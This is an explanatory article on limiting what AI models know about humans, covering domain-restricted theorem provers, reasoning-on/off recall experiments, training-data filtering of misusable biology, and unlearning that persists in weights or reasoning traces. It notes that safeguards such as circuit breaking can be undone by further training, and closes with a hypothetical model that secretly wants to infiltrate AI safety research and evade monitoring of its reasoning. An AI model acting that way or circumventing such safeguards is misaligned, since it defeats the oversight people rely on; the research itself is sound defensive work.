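A domain-restricted model would see many problems that people had selected, and these probably reveal more about people than a falling rock does. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzles contain information about their designers, especially puzzles adapted to represent practical human problems. Engineering data would contain more information about people. Suppose a model reads thousands of building plans in which steps are about 17 centimetres high and handrails about 90. Creatures ten metres tall would not build like this, so the plans are evidence about the bodies of the people who use the stairs, but much weaker evidence about what those people believe or want.

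Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in an algorithmically generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Somebody still has to design the algorithm, but the AI is exposed to far fewer human choices.

Pure mathematics looks like the safest domain. The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a September 2021 online conversation, which they later published. Ngo thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than humans without having any goals in the outside world. He also found it plausible that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI and is being trained.

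Yudkowsky replied that science involves inferring the causes of one's sensory experience, and that humans also do this in mathematics, where it may be impossible to separate from the rest of the work. Ngo answered that a file of particle collider results is very different from the sights and sounds reaching a body that one controls. Yudkowsky then distinguished the question of whether a system must model itself to do science from the question of whether it might be so close to doing so that it starts by accident. Ngo thought such an accident unlikely unless training pushed strongly in that direction. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics is less dangerous in an important way when it does not describe objects on Earth.

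A reader of the published conversation suggested that a theorem prover could discover its situation by reasoning about why it was receiving these theorems and not others. The selection would contain many hints about the process behind it, from which a superintelligence might infer that it was an AI in training on Earth. The person who answered was more cautious and said this would depend on how capable the system was and how it worked. If the theorems came from traditional pure mathematics, a system might become far better than humans at proving them and still not generalise to anything else. This would not apply if people used the prover to speed up real-world computations, such as predicting the output of the language model GPT-4.

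The reader was right that the selection carries information. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) explains that a formal system determines whether a proof is correct, but the rules of mathematics do not determine which statements are worth proving. If each theorem is chosen from a million equally likely candidates, a list of 1,000 theorems can carry up to about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Only part of that information can be about humans. Perhaps any species that does mathematics would study prime numbers, in which case theorems about primes would give the reader no information about who chose them. Theorems about voting systems or card games would give the reader more.

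Letting the system choose its own theorems would remove this source. *Learning Formal Mathematics* describes training agents that start with only the axioms of a formal domain and make up their own conjectures. Someone in an online discussion similarly suggested training a prover on random well-formed statements, after people had typed in the definitions of useful concepts such as the gradient of a function. The list of concepts would still reflect what people find useful.

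People must also communicate with the finished system. A prover that only returns "true" or "false" needs to learn very little about its users, but if users want proofs they can follow, their requests and corrections show what humans find easy or hard to understand. Adding computer programs to the training data reveals more, because programmers name variables after things in the physical world. A participant in another discussion suggested removing all such names before training.

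How much a real prover would infer from these hints depends largely on its inference budget and on whether anything leads it to use that budget on the question. Guesses about who chose the theorems rarely help to prove them, so training on proofs alone may do little to encourage the system to infer anything about its makers, even when the data contain evidence about them.

### Hiding facts about humans

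In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding information about humans from a model to encourage it to answer honestly. When people train a model to answer questions, they reward the answers that look right to them, so the model may learn to predict what a human would say instead of reporting what it has worked out. If the model had too little information about humans to predict them, honest answering might be easier to learn.

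Christiano doubted that this would work. The model's surroundings would almost inevitably contain things that people had made, which reveal something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that. He also argued that training a model to answer questions provides enough information to infer how humans represent the world, even if developers hide everything else. For example, if people ask whether a room is tidy and correct the answers, the model gradually learns what they mean by "tidy".

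His more general worry was about "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only until the other side discovers how things work. The facts about humans stay the same while AI systems get better at inferring them. By contrast, a cryptographer can respond to faster computers with a longer key, since each additional random bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Christiano thought developers might achieve something similar by making the training process itself harder to predict, for instance by involving other machine-learning systems, so that the protection could grow along with the model.

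The leakage objections concern information, because artefacts and corrections bring in evidence that developers meant to leave out. The worry about obscurity mainly concerns computation, because a model may fail to infer the hidden facts even when the evidence is already in the data. A later model with better methods or more compute may be able to infer them.

Christiano also explained why it would be difficult to test whether the facts were hidden. A developer could train a second system, the adversary, to extract facts about humans from the first model's internal calculations, and train the first model until the adversary failed. But if the adversary already encodes the fact that people have ten fingers, it can answer correctly without extracting the number from the model. If the secret varied, like a fresh coin toss for each run, the developer could check whether the adversary was right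 more than half the time. There is only one human species, however, and nobody can repeat the training in many worlds where people have different numbers of fingers.

The developer could instead start with an adversary that knows nothing about humans and train it to answer questions about them, but the adversary might learn the facts from its own training. Giving it less time or computing power makes this less likely, but also makes its failure less informative, because the first model may contain the facts in a form that it can use but the adversary cannot decode. In terms of V-information, the adversary's predictive family would then be too small.

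Christiano preferred to look for methods that work even if an AI has a good model of humans. He was willing to return to hiding information from the AI if other approaches failed, because it would defeat some of his specific arguments for why honest answers are hard to obtain.

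## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model

Some current models have a setting that turns their chain of thought on or off. The weights are the same either way, so if a model can answer a question only when it reasons first, the difference must arise at inference time. Researchers have used this setting to test whether reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored or work out facts it has not stored. The two main studies come from overlapping teams at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, so they are not fully independent.

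### Testing whether a fact is stored

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The models answered every question eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, and another language model marked the roughly 4.5 million answers.

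Two of the ten questions test whether the fact is stored. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it. In the other, it reads the same passage but gets a direct question at the end. The passage is typically about 100 words long and does not contain the answer. If training stored the fact, the model should be most likely to produce it in surroundings like those in which it first occurred. The score for a question q is

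g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers),

and a fact counts as stored ("encoded", in the study's terms) if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions. Reasoning is off for this test, because a model that reasons might infer the answer from other facts.

Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, one in formal wording and one in everyday wording. The other two work in reverse, asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. To count as knowing the fact, a model must score above 0.5 on all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.

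### Five profiles for a fact

Calderon and colleagues combine these results into five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the fact is not stored, and the model does not know it in either mode.
- **Recall failure:** the fact is stored, but the model does not know it even with reasoning.
- **Direct recall:** the fact is stored, and the model knows it without reasoning.
- **Recall with thinking:** the fact is stored, but the model knows it only with reasoning.
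- **Inference without encoding:** the fact is not stored, but the model knows it with reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the 13 models. Gemma3-27B has 27 billion weights and Gemma3-1B has one billion.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
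| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A quick test can therefore greatly understate what a model has stored. Without reasoning, GPT-5 did not know roughly 38% of the facts, but it had stored about seven in eight of those. For Gemma3-1B the share was only about one in seven, so failing the test is much better evidence that a small model has not stored a fact. Some of the gap between stored and known facts comes from the strict definition of knowing, which a model fails if it can name the bassist but not the band.

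The gap between the facts a model stores and those it directly recalls is widest for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it stored. For the least visited fifth, it stored 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. When a training-data filter misses a few documents, the facts in them become rare in the data, and a quick test is most likely to overlook rare facts.

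### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, but only 5 to 15% of the facts that were not stored. Calderon and colleagues also give the second range as 5 to 20%, which fits the table better because GPT-5-mini comes to about 19%. They conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. If reasoning mostly derived answers from other facts, it should matter less whether the answer itself was stored.

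They partly accept one objection to this. A model that never stored the bassist's name may also lack the other facts about the band that it would need to work the name out, so derivation, like recall, would fail more often for facts that are not stored. They reply that each question is about a single link between two things and needs no chain of deductions, which makes recall the simpler explanation.

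They also considered whether reasoning just makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. If so, models should rarely be right nearly every time. But the models trained to reason became more consistently right. The Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step, mostly did not. They were more often right at least once, but less often right nearly every time.

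The figure for facts that are not stored is based on few cases. By this test, Gemini-3-Pro had not stored about 40 of the 2,150 facts, and it worked out about six of those by reasoning.

### Educated guesses

Those six facts have the profile "inference without encoding". Calderon and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where the band Oasis played its first show. A model may not have stored the answer, a club called the Boardwalk. But if it knows that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands often played at it, it can infer the right answer.

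Linking Oasis to the Boardwalk is an educated guess, because new bands could have started at other clubs in Manchester. It belongs in this profile because the model inferred the link from other facts without having stored it. The test measures only whether answers are correct, so it does not distinguish a strict deduction from a guess that is usually right. The inference from base ten to ten fingers would also count.

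The profile may also contain stored facts that both storage questions failed to bring out. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary for general readers, mentions only reasoning over several facts and educated guesses as explanations. For the strongest models, some of the profile may also be measurement error. Gemini-3-Pro had 0.3% of facts in the inference profile, and almost as many, 0.2%, appeared to be known without reasoning although they were not stored. The full study attributes that 0.2% to chance or marking errors.

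Across all 13 models, the profile covers between 0.1% and 3.2% of the facts. This range doesn't estimate how much models can derive in general, because Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and a guess counts only if the model gets it right in most of its answers to all four questions.

### Up to a hundred attempts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined why reasoning helps with simple facts at all. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Without access to search, the models answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The team sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers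 is correct.

Large values of k help to distinguish reasoning that makes the model give a correct answer more often from reasoning that makes available an answer it would otherwise hardly ever give. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 30%. A single attempt succeeds much more often, but with 100 attempts success is almost certain in both modes. If reasoning instead raises the probability from 0.1% to 3%, pass@100 goes from about 10% to about 95%.

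Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. Some of the gain may be luck, since a hundred varied guesses at a year are more likely to include the right one than a hundred similar guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely on the EntityQuestions templates, which have very many possible answers.

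Sampling many answers without reasoning is therefore no substitute for letting the model reason. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model knew an answer perfectly, according to a measure that does not depend on its output, but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

To compare kinds of question, Gekhman and colleagues summarise the gain in one number,

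Ω = Σ k × (ON_k − OFF_k) / OFF_k, divided by Σ k,

where ON_k and OFF_k are pass@k with and without reasoning and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Larger values of k get more weight. One might expect questions that need several steps to gain most from reasoning, but simple questions gained about as much. The complex questions were few, however, and the estimates for them were imprecise. This is good evidence that simple questions benefit, and weaker evidence that the two kinds benefit equally.

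### Meaningless filler

One possible reason is that extra tokens help regardless of their meaning, because the network can compute intermediate results at each one for later tokens to use. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 20.6% of single attempts right without reasoning and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%.

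The model might simply perform better in reasoning mode, for instance because it was trained more in that mode. To test this, the team also ran it in reasoning mode with a single "Let me think." The model did consistently better when the phrase was repeated, and the two versions differ only in length.

Filler produced most of the gain on single attempts, since ordinary reasoning reached about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. But no length of filler fully matched ordinary reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

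This ability seems fairly new. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) got models to solve two hard algorithmic problems with rows of dots in place of reasoning, but only after special training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on competition math problems it had to answer without visible reasoning.

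The mathematics result suggests that filler can support derivation as well as recall, so a gain from filler alone does not show which occurred. It also means that a model with reasoning switched off can still do some extra work if its prompt is long enough. The 100-word passages in the storage test may allow a little of this extra work.

### Lists of recalled facts

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the reasoning on simple questions rarely contained deductions and often listed facts on related topics. They suspected that writing down these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, and called this factual priming.

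To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each piece of Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning. They removed any facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the answer Gemini-2.5-Flash had given. Gemini-2.5-Flash then received the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning or as extra text in the prompt with reasoning off. To control for the extra computation, it also received meaningless text of about the same length. The facts did considerably better than the meaningless text in both arrangements and restored most of the gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the facts worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. The facts still helped after a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer.

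One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The team then deleted the tenth king from that list and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When the team gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

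The model must have stored the king's name, because nobody can deduce it from the names of the nine kings before him. Listing those names helped the model to retrieve it, much as writing out neighbouring rows may help a model to retrieve an entry in a table. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore mistake this retrieval for deduction. It is less clear whether the model had stored that Birendra was the tenth king, or had stored only the order of succession and counted.

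An apparent derivation is therefore often recall, at least for simple facts in models like these. A developer who sees a model reach a fact about people after a page of reasoning should first check whether the fact was in the training data. If it was, better filtering might have prevented the answer, but removing documents that state the fact would not be enough if the model derived it.

### Invented facts

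A model may also invent the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the listed facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but remained. However, the team did not insert false facts, so another problem in an attempt could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answer.

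Keeping only attempts that listed facts, all of which passed a web search check, raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping every attempt that listed facts, without checking them, raised it to 30.2%, so part of the improvement depends on the web search, which brings in information from outside the weights.

### Other models and longer reasoning

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) independently found a similar pattern. Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, from 25.9% to 80.9% on competition mathematics, and from 45.2% to 60.1% and 24.6% to 30.7% on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The model has to derive most of the mathematical answers, so reasoning can help much more there than on a test of memory.

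Ma and Hewitt then trained the model further by rewarding correct answers to the first set of questions. Accuracy rose to 70.0% on new questions from that set and to 34.9% on the second set, which they had not used in training. A test can therefore understate what a model has stored even with reasoning switched on, though they say that the trained model sometimes seems to be just guessing better.

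Reasoning does not help every model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning on facts chosen so that nobody could derive them. Reasoning helped in 18 pairs, with an average gain of 2.3 percentage points. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest. Calderon and colleagues found larger gains for rare facts, but they looked only at facts the models had stored. Many models have probably never stored the answers to Li's rarest questions, which concern such things as the work of little-cited researchers.

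*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one in Qwen3 models. Once reasoning is on, making it longer often adds little. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the length of reasoning in 14 models without tools. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Other models attempted more questions and got many of them wrong. On one set of questions, 95% of one model's new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined.

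Zhao and colleagues explain this with the data processing inequality. If neither the model's weights nor the question contains any information about a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, longer reasoning cannot supply it, but a search can.

### Models that have already read the web

All these experiments use models trained on large amounts of web text, and Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably include it in training data. Their method therefore works well for studying recall, but it gives few chances to observe how a model handles a fact it really lacks.

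They also use a model's answers to infer whether it has stored a fact, without examining its weights or training data. The test can miss a stored fact if neither of its two prompts brings it out. It can also count a guess as a stored fact. For example, a passage about a Glasgow band in 1985 narrows down who the bassist might be. Switching reasoning off does not prevent this, since a network may combine several facts internally before it writes its first token. Raising the threshold for storage from 0.5 to 0.99 did not change the main findings, but a stricter threshold cannot show where a consistently correct answer came from.

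A domain-restricted model would lack whole subjects, whereas GPT-5 lacks scattered details such as the name of a bassist. Such a model might recover unstored facts even less often than the study's low rate suggests, because it would have fewer related facts to guess from. It might instead recover them more often, because the study excluded guessable facts and because some basic facts about people, such as how many fingers they have, leave traces in many kinds of data. To find out, researchers need models whose training data they control.

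## Experiments on models from which knowledge was withheld or removed

Developers can withhold knowledge from a model by filtering the text before training, or they can train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge, which is called unlearning. Filtering is closer to the idea of a domain-restricted model, but it is expensive to study because every experiment requires training a new model from scratch.

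### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they left out documents about areas of biology that could be misused. They then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge in these areas.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for about 6,000 specialist terms and accepts any document with fewer than two, roughly nine in ten. A small language model then classifies the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, between 8% and 10% of the total.

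The model trained on unfiltered text answered about 50% of the questions correctly, where random guessing gives 25%. The filtered models scored close to 25% and did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The 50% is weak evidence of knowledge because always choosing the longest option gives 46%. The team therefore also used a version of the test that left out questions other models could guess from the options alone, and a second version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On this second version, the filtered models scored at chance.

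O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the subject. The models improved, but after 10,000 training steps they still did worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training, failed much sooner. It scrambles a model's internal calculations when the model processes a forbidden topic. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

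O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject, expecting this to make the correct facts harder to learn, but the models' scores often rose. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. A higher score after further training therefore does not always mean that a model has learned the facts.

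A filter can also remove single words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes training models of up to 1.8 billion weights without medical text. With only the medical tokens removed from documents, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The paper also mentions that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents, which shows why short passages matter. Similarly, a model trained without psychology textbooks may still learn some psychology from occasional remarks about impatient users in engineering manuals.

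*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. Its experiments also focus on medicine and use models of up to about one billion weights. The paper cautions that the results may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

Filtering facts out of a model's training data leaves its ability to read intact. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

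EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model scored almost at chance on the closed-book version of the test and nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book version. The small remaining gap may mean that some background knowledge helps in understanding an abstract. Filtering therefore kept the model from recalling the information but not from looking it up. It would be accurate to say that the model lacked this knowledge when it had no documents, but not when it had a search tool.

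Circuit breaking kept models from using the abstracts. But when the team trained the models further on the subject before supplying the abstracts, no combination of safeguards worked. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the open-book result, since a company could keep sensitive facts out of a model's weights and give only trusted users access to a database that contains them.

This is strong evidence about lookup, at least when the right passage is already in the input, but not about derivation, because the abstract states the answer and the model only has to find it. The team also did not train these models to follow instructions or reason at length. A more capable filtered model might be able to work out some of the missing biology from the chemistry and general biology it still has.

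### Models that forget only on the surface

Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer chooses a "forget set" of text or facts and a "retain set" on which performance should stay the same. A simple method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, examined whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something still retains the knowledge. They trained one model on all the data and a second, called the oracle, only on permitted data. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. For comparison, they also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle.

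All three models now behaved alike. When the team trained them on the forbidden material, the oracle and the new network learned it slowly, but the model that had previously learned it relearned it quickly. Its weights had kept much of the necessary information, even though its answers no longer showed this. Testing answers alone therefore can't establish that a model lacks knowledge as fully as one never trained on the material.

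The new network's slow relearning suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distill, meaning to train a fresh network on the unlearned model's output. Distillation can still pass on the removed knowledge, because the new network learns from the probabilities the old one gives to every possible next word, including words it doesn't choose. In one small test, the team made a model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it. The new network quickly learned to tell such stories.

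### When a deleted fact follows from others

A developer may delete a fact and leave the model with everything needed to derive it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with family relations. Suppose a model has stored three facts about an invented family:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Camila's child is Wyatt.

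In one example, a model knows that Camila's husband is Xavier, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Wyatt is Camila's child. It can also apply the rule that a child of a woman's husband is her child too. If a developer deletes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model can still deduce it from the rule and the other two facts.

The deductive closure of a set of facts is those facts plus everything that can be derived from them by repeatedly applying the rules. Wu and colleagues call deleting only fact 3 superficial, because the closure of facts 1 and 2 includes it. Deep unlearning requires the target to lie outside the closure of the remaining facts, so the developer must also delete fact 1 or fact 2. Either is enough, so the sets {3, 1} and {3, 2} are both minimal, meaning that deleting only part of either set would not be enough.

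Additional facts can increase the number of deletions needed. If the model has also stored that Xavier's wife is Camila, and can infer from this that Camila's husband is Xavier, deleting fact 1 achieves nothing unless the developer deletes this fact too. Deleting the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father then requires fewer deletions.

Wu and colleagues measure two things. Let D be the facts a method has deleted, and M a minimal set:

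recall = the largest value, over all minimal sets M, of |D ∩ M| / |M|

Here |D ∩ M| is the number of facts in M that the method deleted. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that M which the model retains. With the original three facts, deleting only fact 3 gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Deleting all three gives a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 0, because it also removes the one fact that could have stayed.

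The team invented 100 people with 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules. They taught the facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then used four methods to try to delete 55 family relations, one at a time. Gradient ascent could delete a target alone without much other damage, but no method averaged 80% on both measures. In the best case, deleting at least 80% of a minimal set left the model with 77% of the other facts. Some targets had a minimal set of more than ten facts.

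A deductive closure, much like Levesque's implicit belief, includes every consequence regardless of how much work it takes to deduce. Wu and colleagues asked the models which facts they still knew and worked out the consequences separately, so they did not test whether the models would draw those conclusions themselves. A model that can reason at all would probably need only a few dozen tokens to apply a rule as short as the one about Camila.

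In a real family, Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so facts 1 and 2 would only make fact 3 likely. A developer who wanted to prevent good guesses as well as deductions would have to delete more.

### Choosing which supporting facts to delete

Later studies apply this idea to facts that models learned in ordinary training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses capable language models to judge whether a deleted fact can still be inferred from related facts the tested model has kept. It finds that evaluations that ignore these connections often considerably overestimate how effective unlearning is.

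Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the least damaging way to block inferences that would recover a deleted fact. They represent people as points and the facts that connect them as lines. For each fact they want to delete, they search for other paths between the same two people from which the fact follows. They then calculate a minimum cut, the set of lines with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path they found. A line has more weight if the model's confidence in that fact is higher, so the method tends to delete facts with low confidence.

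They tested this on relations between characters in the Harry Potter novels, with 100 target facts for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table gives the results for one of their five unlearning methods. "Paths weakened" is 0 if the model is as confident of the supporting facts as it was before unlearning, and 1 if every path is broken. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model still answered the same way.

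| What the team deleted | Qwen: paths weakened | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: paths weakened | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Deleting everything that supports a fact nearly destroys the surrounding knowledge in Gemma. The minimum cut does much less damage, but in Gemma it leaves many paths partly usable. It also cuts only the paths that the search finds, and the search found none for 4% of the targets in Qwen and 7% in Gemma. In Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more paths for the additional targets.

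These scores use multiple-choice questions to measure the model's confidence in the supporting facts, not how often it works out a deleted relation when it has time to reason. The results still suggest that it would be hard to remove a whole subject, such as human psychology, from a finished model, because far more facts support it than support one relation between two characters.

### Answers that disappear and reasoning that does not

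When a model reasons before answering, unlearning may remove a fact from its final answers but leave it in the chain of thought, also called the reasoning trace. Researchers designed most older unlearning methods for models that answer without reasoning first.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied one such method to reasoning models and tested them on WMDP questions. The unlearning had worked, judged by final answers. They then had another language model classify each reasoning trace as irrelevant, adding relevant knowledge, ruling out a wrong option, or supporting the right one. In one model with 8 billion weights, 19.7% of traces fell into the last three groups. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning, or discouraging words such as "wait" that often introduce second thoughts, did not reliably prevent this. The team had more success with a method that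 also scrambles the network's internal representation of the traces.

Some of the 19.7% may not come from stored facts. Each question has four options, and a model never trained on the material would sometimes produce an argument for the right one by chance or through general reasoning.

Invented facts avoid this difficulty. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) taught a reasoning model 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, with a reasoning trace for each, and then made it unlearn some of them. They scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), separately for answers and traces. When they trained the model to replace 1% of the answers with "I don't know", it scored 0.92 for answers but only 0.08 for traces, because it still reasoned through the material before declining to answer.

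Gradient ascent on the traces alone made the model forget more of the answers than gradient ascent on the answers did (0.57 against 0.37), presumably because the model relied on the traces to reach them. This held when 1% of the data was deleted but reversed at 10%.

Yoon and colleagues also found that switching reasoning off can bring an answer back. In one version, they trained the model to write "I don't know" in both the reasoning trace and the answer. After four rounds of training, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but many of the old answers returned when the team forced it to skip the trace or keep it very short. The model may have learned to decline mainly when its trace begins with a refusal. A developer who tests an unlearned model only with its longest reasoning could therefore miss facts that a quick answer would reveal.

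Newer methods try to cover both parts of the output. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning in reasoning models as successful when the trace neither reveals the information nor indirectly reconstructs it. *STaR* (2026) presents another method and tests it on the same fictitious authors.

### Interpreting the gap between trace and answer

A forgotten fact can appear in a model's reasoning trace but not in its answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested whether this shows that the weights still hold the fact, and whether the size of the gap shows how much they hold. The researchers used 60 fictitious authors, each with a short biography containing a distinctive phrase. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to repeat the biography in its trace before answering, and then applied unlearning only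 to the answers. To test the model, they gave it the first six words of the phrase and checked whether the rest appeared.

After unlearning, the complete phrase appeared in 60% of answers and 83% of traces, a gap of 23 percentage points. Li and colleagues then kept the weights the same and replaced the model's own trace with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase, such as "Completing a fact about [author]." The share of correct answers fell from 60% to 37%, a drop equal to the gap. With an empty trace, it fell to 20%. When they repeated the experiment with a different random starting point, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the trace raised the share of correct answers to 100%.

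The gap also depended on how software divided the output into trace and answer. In a second model, unlearning had failed completely and every answer contained the phrase. This model often left out the marker that ends the trace, and the software then counted the whole output as the answer. This produced a gap of −92 points, whereas counting the same text as part of the trace would have produced +92.

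Li and colleagues conclude that a gap between trace and answer does not by itself prove or rule out a hidden memory in the weights. They recommend repeating such tests with a fixed trace and measuring the probability the model gives to each word of the forgotten phrase. In their first model, the correct next word was still the most probable at least 90% of the time, even where the written answers had become much worse. They treat this only as a check on the method, because the six words they supplied make the rest of the phrase easier to guess.

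The audit undermines the gap as a measurement more than it undermines the idea that a trace can reveal stored facts. In one case, the answer repeated the six words and stopped, while the trace gave the invented author's birthplace, birth date and literary prize. None of these details were in the question, so the weights must still have stored them, whatever the gap was. This is harder to establish with real subjects, because a trace may contain something the model has just derived or taken from the question.

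### Does it help if a model must work the knowledge out again?

Even if removal works perfectly and a fact is no longer stored, a capable model might still derive it from what remains or look it up. Lee and colleagues discuss this objection in their online summary, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They list things a developer might want to remove, including security practices at data centres and the fact that the model is an AI system, both of which would matter in a domain-restricted model. They accept that unlearning may only make it harder for an AI to reason about a subject, but argue that this would still reduce the risk.

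A reply in the discussion below the summary gives a more specific reason. A model that has to rederive knowledge will probably need longer and more explicit reasoning, which gives people or software monitoring that reasoning more opportunity to notice the attempt. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by a member of the team, makes the same point using the example of a model that secretly wants to infiltrate AI safety research. If the model does not know where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like, it has to work this out first. The essay adds that this depends on models continuing to reason in ordinary language.

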